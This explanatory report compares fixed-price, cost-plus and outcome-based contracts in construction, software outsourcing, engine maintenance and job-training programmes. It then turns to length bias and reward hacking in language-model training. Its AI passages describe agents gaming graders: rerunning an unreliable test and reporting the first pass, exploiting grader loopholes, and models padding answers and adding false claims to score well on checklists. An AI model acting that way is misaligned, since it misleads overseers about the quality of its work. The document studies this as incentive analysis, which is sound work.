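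Option C treats defects in a similarly uneven way. The two sides share the cost of repairing most kinds of defect that the contractor finds and fixes before completion, but the contractor pays in full for repairs after completion. This gives the contractor a strong reason to avoid defects that will show up during the correction period, but has no effect on those that nobody finds.

### Heathrow Terminal 5

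The best-known success with shared savings is Terminal 5 at London's Heathrow airport. The airport's owner, BAA, wrote its own agreement for the £4.3 billion project. It paid suppliers their actual costs plus an agreed profit and kept the risk of overruns. When a team completed its work for less than the agreed target, a third of the saving went to the suppliers, a third to BAA, and a third into a project-wide pot that paid out at the end. The suppliers therefore shared in savings but had little exposure to overruns, which should discourage shading more than an equal share of both would. The shared pot also gave each supplier a reason to help the others.

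The terminal opened on the planned date in March 2008 and within its budget. The payment rule was one of several unusual things about the project. BAA had spent years planning during a very long public inquiry, had worked with many of the suppliers before, and put its own managers in mixed teams with theirs. It also expected to build more at its airports, which gave suppliers a reason to protect their reputations. There is no similar terminal built under a fixed price to compare it with.

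The baggage system broke down on opening day, and British Airways cancelled hundreds of flights over the following days. Its chief executive, Willie Walsh, told a parliamentary committee that the airline had cut back its testing because building work was running late. The project met its date and budget targets, but doing so reduced preparation for the opening, which those targets did not cover.

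### HS2

HS2, the high-speed railway between London and Birmingham, shows that making contractors pay a share of overruns can achieve little when the target is wrong. HS2 Ltd, the government-owned company in charge, hired four joint ventures to build the tunnels, bridges and earthworks on target-cost terms. When the government approved construction in April 2020, it set HS2 Ltd a target of £40.3 billion for the London to Birmingham section, within a budget of £44.6 billion, and expected trains to run between 2029 and 2033. By late 2024, HS2 Ltd's estimate had reached £54 billion to £66 billion, also in 2019 prices.

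Official reviews in 2025 put much of the blame on how the project began. Mark Wild, HS2 Ltd's new chief executive, concluded that construction started before the designs and legal consents were settled, and that the early estimates were too optimistic. James Stewart's review of the government's major transport projects, published in June 2025, also criticised the pressure to begin before the plans were ready. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told Parliament that month that the line could not open by 2033, and that the causes included ineffective contracts, changes of scope and poor management.

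Bajari and Tadelis's model would have predicted trouble for a fixed price here too, because the plans were far from complete. Contractors would probably have refused the job, charged heavily for the risk or claimed extra payment for each change. Makovšek and Bridge find that contracts that require high certainty about cost carry a disproportionate premium on large projects, because bidders add a margin for what they can't predict.

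The overrun also has causes outside the contracts. Construction prices rose sharply after 2020, and ministers delayed work at Euston station and cancelled the line north of Birmingham. The Terminal 5 and HS2 contracts both covered contractors' costs and shared savings, but BAA settled its design over many years and HS2 Ltd did not. That probably explains more of the difference between the two projects than their share rates do.

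## Contract records from software and IT outsourcing

Software suppliers often bill some jobs at a fixed price and others by time and materials, and a few have let researchers compare the results. Their work resembles the import tool much more than road building does, and some of the records include a quality rating, which construction files rarely contain. Much of the evidence comes from Indian companies that write software for foreign buyers.

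### Higher quality under a fixed price

Gopal and Koka studied 100 projects by a leading Indian supplier in *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010). Quality was higher on the fixed-price projects than on the time-and-materials ones, the opposite of what the shading example predicts. They argue that a supplier that pays for its own overruns has to work efficiently, so it assigns better-trained people to its fixed-price projects. Higher quality was associated with higher profit margins only on the fixed-price projects.

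Gopal and Koka's earlier paper, *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance* (2009), describes what seem to be the same projects in more detail. The supplier was in Bangalore and had about 5,000 employees. The sample contained 61 fixed-price and 44 time-and-materials projects. The manager responsible for the business side of each project answered five questions about its quality. After adjusting for project size and length, changes in requirements, staff turnover, the buyer's experience and other factors, Gopal and Koka found that fixed-price projects scored 0.265 points higher on the questionnaire's scale, and the difference was statistically significant.

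These ratings came from the supplier, not the buyers. Gopal and Koka defend this by arguing that buyers find software quality hard to judge even after delivery. For 46 projects they could also check the ratings against defect records, and managers gave lower ratings to projects with more defects and modification requests. But in the same calculation, managers rated fixed-price projects 0.376 points higher than other projects with equal defects, requests, length and effort. They may have seen merits that defect counts miss, or thought better of fixed-price projects for some other reason.

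Even if the ratings are right, the result fits a version of the shading model in which cutting quality can cost the supplier money. The original model assumes that it always saves money, which is often untrue of software. Suppose the developer of the import tool skips an hour of design review, and this causes two hours of repairs before the company accepts the tool. If each hour costs $80, a fixed-price developer saves $80 on the review and then spends $160 on the repairs. A developer on time and materials, who makes $20 on every hour, loses $20 of profit on the review and gains $40 on the repairs.

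A fixed-price developer who skips an hour of writing notes for maintainers, however, keeps the $80, because the omission causes no repairs before acceptance. A fixed price should therefore encourage quality that prevents rework before the buyer accepts the job and discourage quality that matters only later. Gopal and Koka's findings count against the broad claim that fixed prices lower quality, but a five-question rating by the supplier's own manager is a weak test of what happens to quality that goes unchecked.

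Later maintenance can strengthen the incentive to cut quality. Fink and Lichtenstein list an earlier study of 17 fixed-price software contracts in which the suppliers did the major maintenance on time and materials. If code that is hard to maintain brings the same supplier more paid hours, then r, the future profit lost by cutting quality, is negative, and even a cost-plus supplier would gain by writing such code.

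The staffing explanation also limits what buyers can learn from the comparison. If a supplier has a fixed number of good programmers, moving them to fixed-price projects leaves weaker ones for its other projects. One buyer might get better work by switching to a fixed price, but if all buyers switched, the supplier would have no other projects to take good programmers from. Something similar could happen with AI agents if a provider short of computing capacity reserved its strongest model for flat-fee tasks, where it pays for failed attempts itself.

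Gopal and Koka mainly studied how flexible the two sides were about payment, warranties, testing, disputes and project management. On time-and-materials projects, more flexibility went with higher quality. On fixed-price projects, it made almost no difference to quality but went with higher profit for the supplier. Each extra point of flexibility reduced the quality advantage of a fixed price by 0.262, about as much as the average quality gap between the two contract types. Buyers on friendly terms with their supplier may therefore gain little from a fixed price, perhaps because the supplier assigns better people than the contract requires or extends the warranty without charge.

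### Six suppliers and one set of tests

None of these comparisons holds the job constant. Jørgensen's *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing* does, but it covers only fixed-price contracts. In September 2012, he posted an 11-page specification for a small database system on vWorker, an online marketplace for programming work. He received 16 proposals, priced from $99 to $15,660, and paid six suppliers their asking price to build the same system. All six had excellent ratings from earlier customers. He accepted a system only once it had passed every test he had written beforehand.

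He then measured things that the tests did not. An outside programmer judged how readable the code was, and each supplier estimated how long it would need to add a particular extension.

| Supplier | Price | Hours worked | Major errors found in acceptance testing | Estimated hours for the extension | Readability of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $412 | 29 | 4 | 2 | Good |
| B | $799 | 84 | 13 | 12 | Medium |
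| C | $1,250 | 187 | 7 | 22 | Medium |
| D | $2,177 | 242 | 7 | 17 | Medium |
| E | $5,177 | 527 | 16 | 54 | Very poor |
| F | $5,684 | 474 | 5 | 40 | Poor |

All six systems eventually passed, but extending supplier E's would take 27 times as long as extending supplier A's. A strict acceptance check under a fixed price can therefore still leave large differences in the qualities it doesn't cover. Differences in skill seem to explain these better than saved effort does, because the supplier that worked the fewest hours wrote the most readable code. But suppliers E and F, which ran far over their estimates, may also have stopped caring about tidy code, and six suppliers are too few to separate that explanation from skill.

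Jørgensen also analysed 8,571 fixed-price projects on the same marketplace, each worth more than $1,000 and with at least two bidders. Of these, 38 percent failed, meaning that the buyer or supplier cancelled the project or the buyer rated the result 3 or less out of 10. The risk of failure was less than half as high when the buyer rehired a supplier, after adjusting for price and the supplier's record. The hope of more work may have made these suppliers more careful, but the buyers also knew from experience which suppliers were good.

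### Contracts with goals that are hard to measure

Large companies often outsource the running of their computer systems to cut costs and improve service at the same time. Costs are easy to measure but service quality is not, so these contracts are a good place to look for the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement* (2012), by Fitoussi and Gurbaxani, looks for this problem in 55 contracts. Cost reduction was a main aim of most of them, but the importance given to quality varied.

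Contracts with some goals that were hard to measure were less likely to attach strong incentives to the easily measured ones, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani give the example of Xerox, which set detailed performance measures for many aspects of its contract with the computer services company EDS but left out some less tangible goals. Some years later, Xerox felt that EDS had invested too little in the work those goals needed.

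A buyer could respond by measuring more things, and the contracts that emphasised hard-to-measure goals did use more performance measures. But contracts with more measures had less satisfactory outcomes. According to Fitoussi and Gurbaxani, suppliers' executives often describe exceeding many service targets and still leaving the customer unhappy. Imperfect measures may worsen outcomes by drawing effort toward the measures themselves. Buyers may also write longer lists of measures for projects they already expect to be difficult, which the study can't rule out because it reports correlations. A developer who keeps adding tests to an AI agent's grader would have reason for concern only if the first explanation is right.

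### Price caps and other hybrids

Time-and-materials bills can grow far beyond what the buyer planned. *The Power of Renegotiation and Monitoring in Software Outsourcing* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a time-and-materials contract between British Columbia's Ministry of Health and IBM. The ministry expected to pay $16.2 million, but after renegotiation the figure was $73.5 million, for much more work.

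Many buyers therefore combine features of the two types. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013), in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, examined 270 software contracts that a leading international bank had signed. About a third were neither plain fixed-price nor plain time-and-materials contracts. They sorted the whole set into five types:

| Contract type | Settled before work starts | Open to change during the work |
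|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | Full specification and price | Nothing |
| Fixed price | Full specification and price | Both, through an agreed procedure |
| Mixed | A fixed price for some parts, daily rates for others | Depends on the part |
| Capped time-and-materials | Rough specification, daily rates and a maximum price | Details of the software |
| Time-and-materials | Rough specification and daily rates | Details of the software and the total cost |

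A mixed contract often splits the job by stage. For the import tool, the company could pay by the hour while the developer studies the regional offices' spreadsheets and writes a specification, then agree on a fixed price for the programming and testing.

A price cap creates stranger incentives. Suppose the developer charges $100 an hour up to a maximum of $11,000 and has to finish the tool whatever it costs. The developer's cost is still $80 an hour.

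| Hours the job takes | Profit, time-and-materials | Profit, capped at $11,000 | Profit, fixed price of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $4,400 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 110 | $2,200 | $2,200 | $1,200 |
| 130 | $2,600 | $600 | −$400 |
| 150 | $3,000 | −$1,000 | −$2,000 |

The developer earns the most profit if the job takes exactly 110 hours. Up to that point, each extra hour adds $20 of profit, so the developer has a small reason to pad the hours. Beyond it, each extra hour costs the developer $80, as under a fixed price. Lowering the cap leaves less room for padding but makes an honest developer more likely to reach the cap and start cutting corners. A customer who sets a spending limit on an AI agent billed by the token has a similar arrangement with the provider, except that the agent usually stops at the limit and the provider doesn't pay to finish the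 job.

Fink and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 paper by Kalnins and Mayer, argue that a cap suits jobs with moderate uncertainty. The buyer and supplier can change the plans without renegotiating as long as the bill stays below the cap, and the supplier has a reason to control costs as the bill approaches it. The supplier also has less reason to reduce quality than under a fixed price, at least until the bill reaches the cap. Capped contracts also suit firms that have not worked together before, because the buyer doesn't yet trust the supplier enough to accept an open-ended bill.

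An ordinary fixed-price software contract includes a procedure for changing the specification, and the supplier can overcharge for changes because it knows the system better than any competitor. A firm fixed price protects the buyer against this risk by forbidding changes. The bank used firm fixed prices mainly when it had little uncertainty about what it wanted and little experience with the supplier. It could use them only for jobs it had designed almost completely in advance, so they were rare.

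### Why larger projects get different contracts

Buyers tend to use time-and-materials contracts for larger software projects, usually because large projects are thought to be harder to estimate. Fink and Lichtenstein tested a more specific explanation on the contracts of a leading European bank. A full specification costs more to write for a large project, so buyers write less detail for each unit of work and then can't agree on a fixed price. The results support this, since a project's price had no separate effect on the type of contract once they accounted for the amount of detail. Size also mattered less when the specification was detailed, which suggests that a buyer willing to pay for a thorough specification can use a fixed price for a large project.

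Suppliers may want the reverse. Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan note in *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* (2008) that time-and-materials projects earn Indian suppliers more profit on average. But in the 93 projects they studied, the supplier preferred a fixed price for large, long projects with big teams. It preferred time and materials when it ran a high risk of losing staff during the project.

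A supplier's private knowledge of its costs is worth more on a large job. If the developer knows that the import tool will take 100 hours and the company believes it will take 130, a fixed price based on the company's estimate gives the developer 30 hours' pay for work that isn't needed. On a job ten times the size, the same percentage error gives the developer 300 hours' extra pay. Under time and materials, the developer could collect this money only by padding the bill.

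The contract on file is therefore a compromise between two sides that may want different things. The research samples also seem not to be typical of the largest contracts. In most of them, between 15 and 42 percent of projects used time and materials. Huang and colleagues quote a KPMG count of IT outsourcing deals signed in 2017, in which time-and-materials contracts made up only about 2 percent of the value and fixed-price contracts more than 49 percent, though these deals include much besides software development.

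### The selection problem

If buyers choose fixed prices for simple, well-specified jobs, fixed-price projects will have better results even if the type of contract has no effect. Suppose a supplier completes 100 simple projects, which score 8 out of 10 for quality, and 100 complicated ones, which score 6, regardless of contract type. If buyers use a fixed price for 80 of the simple projects and 20 of the complicated ones, the fixed-price projects average 7.6 and the others 6.4.

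A fixed price could even lower quality. If it took half a point off every project, the fixed-price average would be 7.1, still well above 6.4. The same doubt applies to Gopal and Koka's advantage of 0.265 points, although they adjusted for project size and changes in requirements, which removes the part of the problem that their records can capture.

Gopal and Koka also tried to correct for unrecorded reasons behind the choice of contract, using a method named after the economist James Heckman. A statistical model first predicts which type of contract each project would get from its recorded features. If a project got a fixed price when those features pointed to time and materials, for instance, some unrecorded factor was probably at work. The researcher uses the prediction to calculate an estimate of these unrecorded factors and includes it when estimating the effect of the contract on quality.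 Their results stayed broadly the same after this correction.

Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan used a related method, endogenous switching regression, which estimates separate profit equations for fixed-price and time-and-materials projects, with a similar correction in each. Researchers can then estimate what a fixed-price project would have earned under a time-and-materials contract, a comparison a supplier would want to make before signing.

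Both methods are most reliable when something influences the type of contract but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Competition among suppliers may let buyers insist on a fixed price, but it may also make suppliers work harder to keep their customers. The estimated effect of the contract would then include some of the effect of that extra effort. Random assignment would avoid this problem, but companies rarely choose contracts for important software at random.

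A contract can affect a project indirectly as well as directly, a distinction made in the title of Jørgensen, Mohagheghi and Grimstad (2017), *Direct and indirect connections between type of contract and software project outcome*. For example, time-and-materials contracts usually start with loose requirements, so buyers have to stay in close contact with the developers, and that contact might improve the project. Adjusting for the buyer's involvement would remove this benefit from the contract's estimated effect. Without the adjustment, the estimate might include benefits from buyers who would have been involved anyway.

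### How unstable the findings on contract choice are

The evidence is mixed on whether buyers choose contracts as economic models predict, which makes it harder for researchers to correct for that choice. Bajari and Tadelis's model predicts that uncertain projects will use time-and-materials contracts. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, a 2003 study of 93 projects from a leading Indian supplier, supports this. Uncertain requirements helped to explain the choice of contract, along with team size and staff shortages. In Gopal and Koka's 105 projects, however, fixed-price and time-and-materials projects did not differ significantly in how much the requirements changed, how many staff left or how much special training the work needed.

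*Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement* (Shi and Susarla, 2009) offers one reason for such differences. It examines IT contracts that companies had filed with US regulators, half of which ran for four years or more. Complexity influenced the choice between fixed price and cost-plus for one-off deals, but not where the two sides expected to do business again. A supplier that wants more work risks losing it by overcharging for changes, so a buyer can safely agree to a fixed price even for a complicated job. Suppliers with a reputation for bargaining fairly were more likely to get fixed-price contracts, and those with a reputation for cutting costs were more likely to get cost-plus ones.

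*Transaction Cost Economics and Industry Maturity in IT Outsourcing* (Dongus, Yetton and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 29 studies, which covered 6,343 projects in 23 separate samples. It found an average correlation of 0.10 between uncertainty and the use of time and materials, which is weak. If half of all projects were uncertain and half used time and materials, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55 percent of the uncertain projects used time and materials, compared with 45 percent of the others.

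The samples behind the average also disagree widely. Only 9 of the 22 datable samples significantly supported the prediction. The average correlation was 0.14 in samples from 2001 or earlier and 0.05 in later ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The result also depends on how researchers measure uncertainty. In the early samples, the correlation was 0.23 for uncertain requirements and 0.05 for technical complexity. In the later samples, no measure gave a significant result, and the correlation for organisational complexity was slightly negative.

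Dongus and colleagues think the industry matured. Services became more standard, buyers learned what projects should cost, and suppliers had fewer chances to exploit them, so buyers needed less protection from the type of contract. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of 12 early samples with 10 later ones, and many other things changed after 2001. Only eight of the 29 studies set out to test the link between uncertainty and contract type.

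The weak link between a project's recorded complexity and its contract type makes it less likely that fixed-price projects show better quality merely because buyers recorded them as simpler. But other factors that may affect the choice of contract, such as bargaining power and the supplier's access to skilled people, are harder to measure. A supplier that is short of good programmers may refuse a fixed price because it fears an overrun, and then do poor work on time and materials because of the same shortage. Its records would make fixed-price contracts look better than they are.

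## Evaluations of programmes that paid for outcomes

Under an outcome-based contract, the buyer checks the effects of the work instead of the finished work itself, so a supplier loses money if cutting corners spoils the result. Evaluators have studied such contracts in aircraft maintenance and in schemes that help unemployed people find work. The aircraft-engine contracts probably improved the work, while job-training centres in the US learned to improve their performance figures instead. The UK's Work Programme had elements of both.

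### Aircraft engines that earn by the hour

Rolls-Royce offers airlines two ways of paying for engine maintenance. Under time and materials, the airline pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work. Under a performance-based contract, often called "power by the hour", the airline pays a fee for each hour the aircraft flies, and Rolls-Royce bears the cost of repairs. Serguei Netessine, who studied these contracts, told Knowledge at Wharton that the customer pays only when the product works.

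Suppose an engine breakdown needs $400,000 of parts and labour and prevents 100 hours of flying. On time and materials with a 25 percent margin, the engine maker earns $100,000 from the breakdown. If the airline instead pays $200 per flying hour, the maker loses $420,000, nearly all of it the repair bill. The hourly fee therefore works much like a fixed price for maintenance. The maker also pays for its own skimped work for as long as the contract lasts, whereas a builder on a fixed price may have left long before a hidden fault appears.

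This may not make engines more reliable. Guajardo Andrades (2012), in *Services in Manufacturing Industries*, points out that the maker might spend its money on spare parts or faster repairs instead. Regulation and concern for reputation may keep engines reliable under any contract. Airlines that no longer pay for repairs may also treat their engines less carefully.

Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, used Rolls-Royce's records from July 2002 to July 2007 to test whether performance-based contracts made engines more reliable. Their main sample was 305 engines, belonging to 48 customers, that had been removed from an aircraft at least once for an unplanned repair. Engines on performance contracts flew an average of 6,575 hours between unplanned removals, against 6,016 for those on time and materials. After a standard adjustment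 for age, model, fleet size and similar factors, the gap shrank to 30 hours, indistinguishable from zero.

However, the airlines had chosen their own contracts, and an airline that expects engine trouble has more reason to want insurance against repair bills. If performance contracts attracted engines that would face harder use, a simple comparison would hide the benefit. After a correction for this choice, similar to the one Gopal and Koka used for software projects, the estimated gain was about 2,500 flying hours. Across several versions of the calculation, engines were 25 to 40 percent more reliable under performance contracts.

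The size of that estimate is uncertain, because the study had no data on any factor that affected the choice of contract but was otherwise unrelated to reliability. A 2009 draft of the same study put the gain at 10 to 25 percent. Among the 56 engines with two or more unplanned removals, the effect was similar but not statistically significant. The study had no data on cost, so it is unclear whether airlines paid more for the extra reliability than it was worth to them.

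Engines on performance contracts averaged 0.56 planned removals each over the five years, compared with 0.35 for the others, and more planned maintenance went with fewer breakdowns. But the contract still had an effect among engines with equal numbers of planned removals, which suggests that Rolls-Royce also did better work at each visit. Airlines can't see how thoroughly the workshop inspects their engines, so paying for the outcome seems to have improved quality that the customer couldn't check.

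### Job-training centres that chose the day of the count

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 620 local centres in the US to train poor and unemployed people. Courty and Marschke (2011) report in *The JTPA Incentive System* that states increased the budgets of centres that beat their targets, by 7 percent on average and by almost 60 percent in a few cases. Centres had to spend at least 70 percent of the award on training and could give the rest to staff. One of the main targets was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme.

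Congress wanted the training to raise trainees' earning power. Measuring this means estimating what trainees would have earned without training. According to Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, an experiment that did so at just 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million. The Labor Department settled for employment figures that centres could report every year.

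Centres had up to 90 days after training ended to record that a trainee had left. Their best strategy was to record the departure of anyone with a job immediately and keep everyone else enrolled until they found work or the 90 days ran out. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a 2011 book edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, Courty and Marschke report that this strategy raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent, an increase that did not require better training.

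An AI agent has a similar option if it can rerun an unreliable test and report the first pass. If a faulty import tool passes the test 20 percent of the time, an agent allowed five tries has a 67 percent chance of getting a pass.

The centres also had a choice at the end of each year. For example, a centre with a target of 60 percent might have signed off 100 trainees and still have 20 unemployed ones enrolled.

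| Trainees with jobs, out of 100 signed off | Unemployed trainees the centre should sign off now | Employment rate for the year | Unemployed trainees carried into next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 62.5% | 0 |
| 66 | 10 | 60.0% | 10 |
| 55 | 20 | 45.8% | 0 |

A centre well above its target can sign off its unemployed trainees and still meet the target. A centre that has already missed the target can sign them off too, since a worse figure doesn't affect its award. Only a centre close to its target has a reason to delay. Real centres behaved in roughly this way: they kept unemployed trainees on the books longer than employed ones, but signed them off sooner near the end of the year, especially if the centre was far above or far below its target. This is strong evidence that the awards caused the delays, because there is no obvious teaching reason for a trainee's leaving date to depend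 on the centre's running average.

The government could discount the misleading figures if manipulating leaving dates did no other harm. Courty and Marschke distinguish such bookkeeping from *gaming*, which wastes resources or harms the real objective. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) used their earnings data from the experiment at the 16 centres and found that the manipulation had harmed the programme's objective. Trainees gained less at centres that manipulated leaving dates more. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained that month gained less. The comparison between centres is weaker evidence than the pattern in June, because badly run centres might both manipulate more and teach worse.

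### Choosing trainees who would do well anyway

The centres could also improve their figures by choosing whom to train. Suppose one applicant has an 80 percent chance of finding a job without training and an 85 percent chance with it, while another's chances are 20 and 50 percent. The first would add more to the centre's employment rate, but training would raise the second's chances by six times as much. Researchers call a preference for the first kind of applicant *cream skimming*. Because the targets were averages, a centre short of promising applicants could do better by leaving part of its budget unspent.

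The Labor Department tried to correct for this by adjusting each centre's target. In 1987, a ten-point higher share of welfare recipients lowered a centre's employment target by about 2.8 points. Nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke examined also rewarded centres in 1988 for enrolling groups such as high-school dropouts. These measures reduced the incentive to turn away a whole group, but a centre could still pick the most employable people within each group.

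Staff preferred applicants who were ready for work, a practice known as cream skimming, but its harm is difficult to prove because it wastes money only if those applicants benefited less from the training. Heckman and colleagues found that eligibility rules, people's own decisions and lack of information about the programme also helped determine who took part. Barnow and Smith (2004) surveyed the evidence in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and concluded that the incentives had mostly failed to increase the average benefit of training but did induce cream skimming and strategic reporting.

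The department kept revising its measures. It began to count employment three months after trainees left, partly to discourage quick placements in jobs that wouldn't last. Centres seem to have offered more intensive training as a result, but some may also have paid for expenses such as transport to keep people in work until they were counted. The department also dropped a low-cost target that it thought discouraged longer courses. Centres then offered more classroom vocational training, which turned out to raise earnings the least. Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which managers learn to game a measure, officials notice and change it, and managers learn to game the new one. A developer who patches an AI agent's grader each time the agent finds a loophole should expect a similar cycle.

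### The Work Programme and the hardest to place

The UK's Work Programme ran from 2011 to 2017 and took nearly 2 million unemployed people. The government paid contractors mainly for getting people into work and keeping them there, and left them free to decide how. According to the Cabinet Office's *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020*, the programme cost £2.9 billion and participants found 630,000 jobs lasting 13 or 26 weeks. That is about £4,600 a job, including jobs that people would have found without help.

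The government referred people to the contractors, so unlike the American centres, the contractors had little chance to pick their clients. They could still favour the clients who were easiest to place, known here as *creaming*, and give the hardest to place little more than the minimum, known as *parking*. One of the programme's aims was to improve support for the hardest to place. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) gives the example of people claiming Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose health limits their work.

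Suppose a contractor receives £5,000 for each lasting job, and £600 of support would improve any client's chances:

| Client | Chance of a job without support | Chance with support | Extra expected income for the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ready for work | 80% | 82% | £100 |
| Out of practice | 30% | 45% | £750 |
| Long-term illness | 5% | 15% | £500 |

The contractor helps only the second client. It can expect £4,000 from the first without doing anything, and it parks the third, although the government might be willing to spend £600 for a ten-point improvement. A payment of £7,000 for clients like the third would make it worthwhile for the contractor to support them.

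The programme used this remedy, sorting people into nine payment groups, largely by the benefit they had been claiming, and paying more for those it expected to be harder to place. But people on the same benefit can have very different prospects, and a contractor that has met them knows much more about them than a price list can reflect. Carter and Whitworth report that evaluation evidence suggests creaming and parking remained common. That evidence included interviews with participants and staff, which can show that a practice exists but give little idea of how many people it kept out of work.

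The programme still seems to have helped many of its clients. The Department for Work and Pensions' *The Work Programme* (2020) compared participants with similar people who had not taken part. Participants spent 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits, and the department calculated a return of £3.21 for each £1 spent. These figures cover people aged 25 and over who had been claiming benefits as jobseekers for a year. This was the largest payment group but not the hardest to help, so the figures are limited evidence about parking. The Cabinet Office's *The work programme* notes that some kinds of participant benefited less than others even within this group. The department's study compares the programme with no programme, so it doesn't show whether paying the same contractors a flat fee would have worked better or worse.

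Koning and Heinrich (2013) describe cases where distorted behaviour led officials to abandon outcome-based contracts and either return to fixed payments or bring the work back in-house. A milder remedy is to require a minimum service for every client, though the UK government's *Effective contracting of employment and health services* reports divided opinion on how detailed the requirements should be.

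### Conditions for paying on outcomes

The differences between the three programmes suggest what a buyer should check before paying for results.

| Condition | Aircraft engines | US job training | Work Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier earns more only when the buyer gains | Largely met: airlines need the flying hours, and the maker pays for repairs | Not met: the targets counted jobs, whether or not training had led to them | Partly met: jobs had to last, but contractors also earned money from people who needed no help |
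| The supplier can't influence how or when anyone measures the result | Met: an airline knows how many hours it flew | Not met: centres chose the leaving date | Largely met: the length of the job was set in advance |
| The supplier can't profit by favouring easy cases | Largely met: airlines chose the contract, and may have brought the harder cases | Not met: centres chose their trainees | Not met: contractors chose whom to help |

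Three programmes are too few to show that these conditions are sufficient, and the engine maker also had a valuable reputation to protect. But the conditions are easy to apply to an AI agent's work, whether the provider charges for each customer question the agent resolves or each file it imports.

If the import tool's supplier earns $2 for each file that loads without repair, and the tool can reject files as "invalid" without penalty, the supplier can avoid the untidy ones. The company could prevent this by basing payment on the share of all files that load, or by paying more for files from offices with messy records. If the supplier's own software decides whether a file needed repair, the supplier controls the measurement, so the company's staff should keep the count.

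Tying the supplier's income to the buyer's gain is harder. If the old tool loaded 70 percent of files and the new one loads 90 percent, most of the payment is for files that would have loaded anyway. The company could measure the improvement in a few weeks by sending a random tenth of its files through the old system, and then pay only for that improvement. The comparison would still miss damage that takes longer to appear, such as silently merged records, so the supplier would also have to pay for later repairs, as the engine maker does.

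## Training experiments on length bias in language models

The American job-training centres improved their employment figures by choosing when to measure employment. A language model in training can similarly improve its score by writing more if its grader slightly favours longer answers, because writing more is easier than writing better. If the comparison with contracts holds, models trained with such graders should pad their answers, and penalising length should reduce the padding at some risk to quality.

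### How a grader comes to favour long answers

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one a person, or another language model, preferred. The developer fits a score R so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The comparison records don't include the reasons for each choice. If longer answers win more often, perhaps because they contain more information, the reward model can predict many choices from length alone. If the answers in each pair differ by 100 tokens and the longer one wins 60 percent of the time, a score based only on length would rise by 0.41 for every 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards higher scores. An answer 500 tokens longer would score about 2 points more, which corresponds to an 88 percent chance of winning,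 although nobody compared answers that far apart in length.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which slows this process without removing its cause.

### The 2023 finding

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. They trained a small Llama model on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply. To remove the effect of length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band.

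They also trained models without a reward model. The reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target length, so an answer of exactly L tokens scored 1 and an answer half as long scored 0.5.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after normal training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at similar lengths | 2% | 53% | 27% |
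| Preferred to the starting model after normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Preferred to the starting model after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned preferences. But the judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have favoured long answers themselves. Length also did not fully explain the judges' preferences. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges preferred it only 48 percent of the time on WebGPT, although these answers were longer on average than those from the length-trained model. Training for length, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, probably made answers more descriptive as well as longer.

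The length bias was much stronger in the reward models than in the data. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in only 56 to 63 percent of pairs, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models had high confidence about only a few pairs, and in most of those the longer answer was the preferred one. Rebalancing the data so that longer answers had no advantage worked well on Stack, where answers became shorter than the starting model's and the judges preferred them to those from normal training. On RLCD, however, the correlation with length was still 0.62.

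### Length in newer models

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures surplus text on prompts that need only a short answer. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, produced the least, less than much more capable models such as GPT-5. Newer models tend to produce more surplus text, but the correlation is only 0.21, so the trend explains about 4 percent of the variation.

Many developers now grade open-ended answers against checklists, which can also reward length. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that about 90 percent of the weight in their medical and science checklists rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9 percent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble.

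Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions with a grader that applied the checklists fairly accurately. The model's answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model. When given the checklist, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The researchers trained each version only once and call the link between checklist design and these losses a correlation, but the reversal in preferences is too large to be an artifact of the judging.

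Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can be long-winded for a different reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that on trivial problems their outputs can be tens or even hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary models, with little gain in accuracy. On harder problems, accuracy first rises with the length of the working and then falls.

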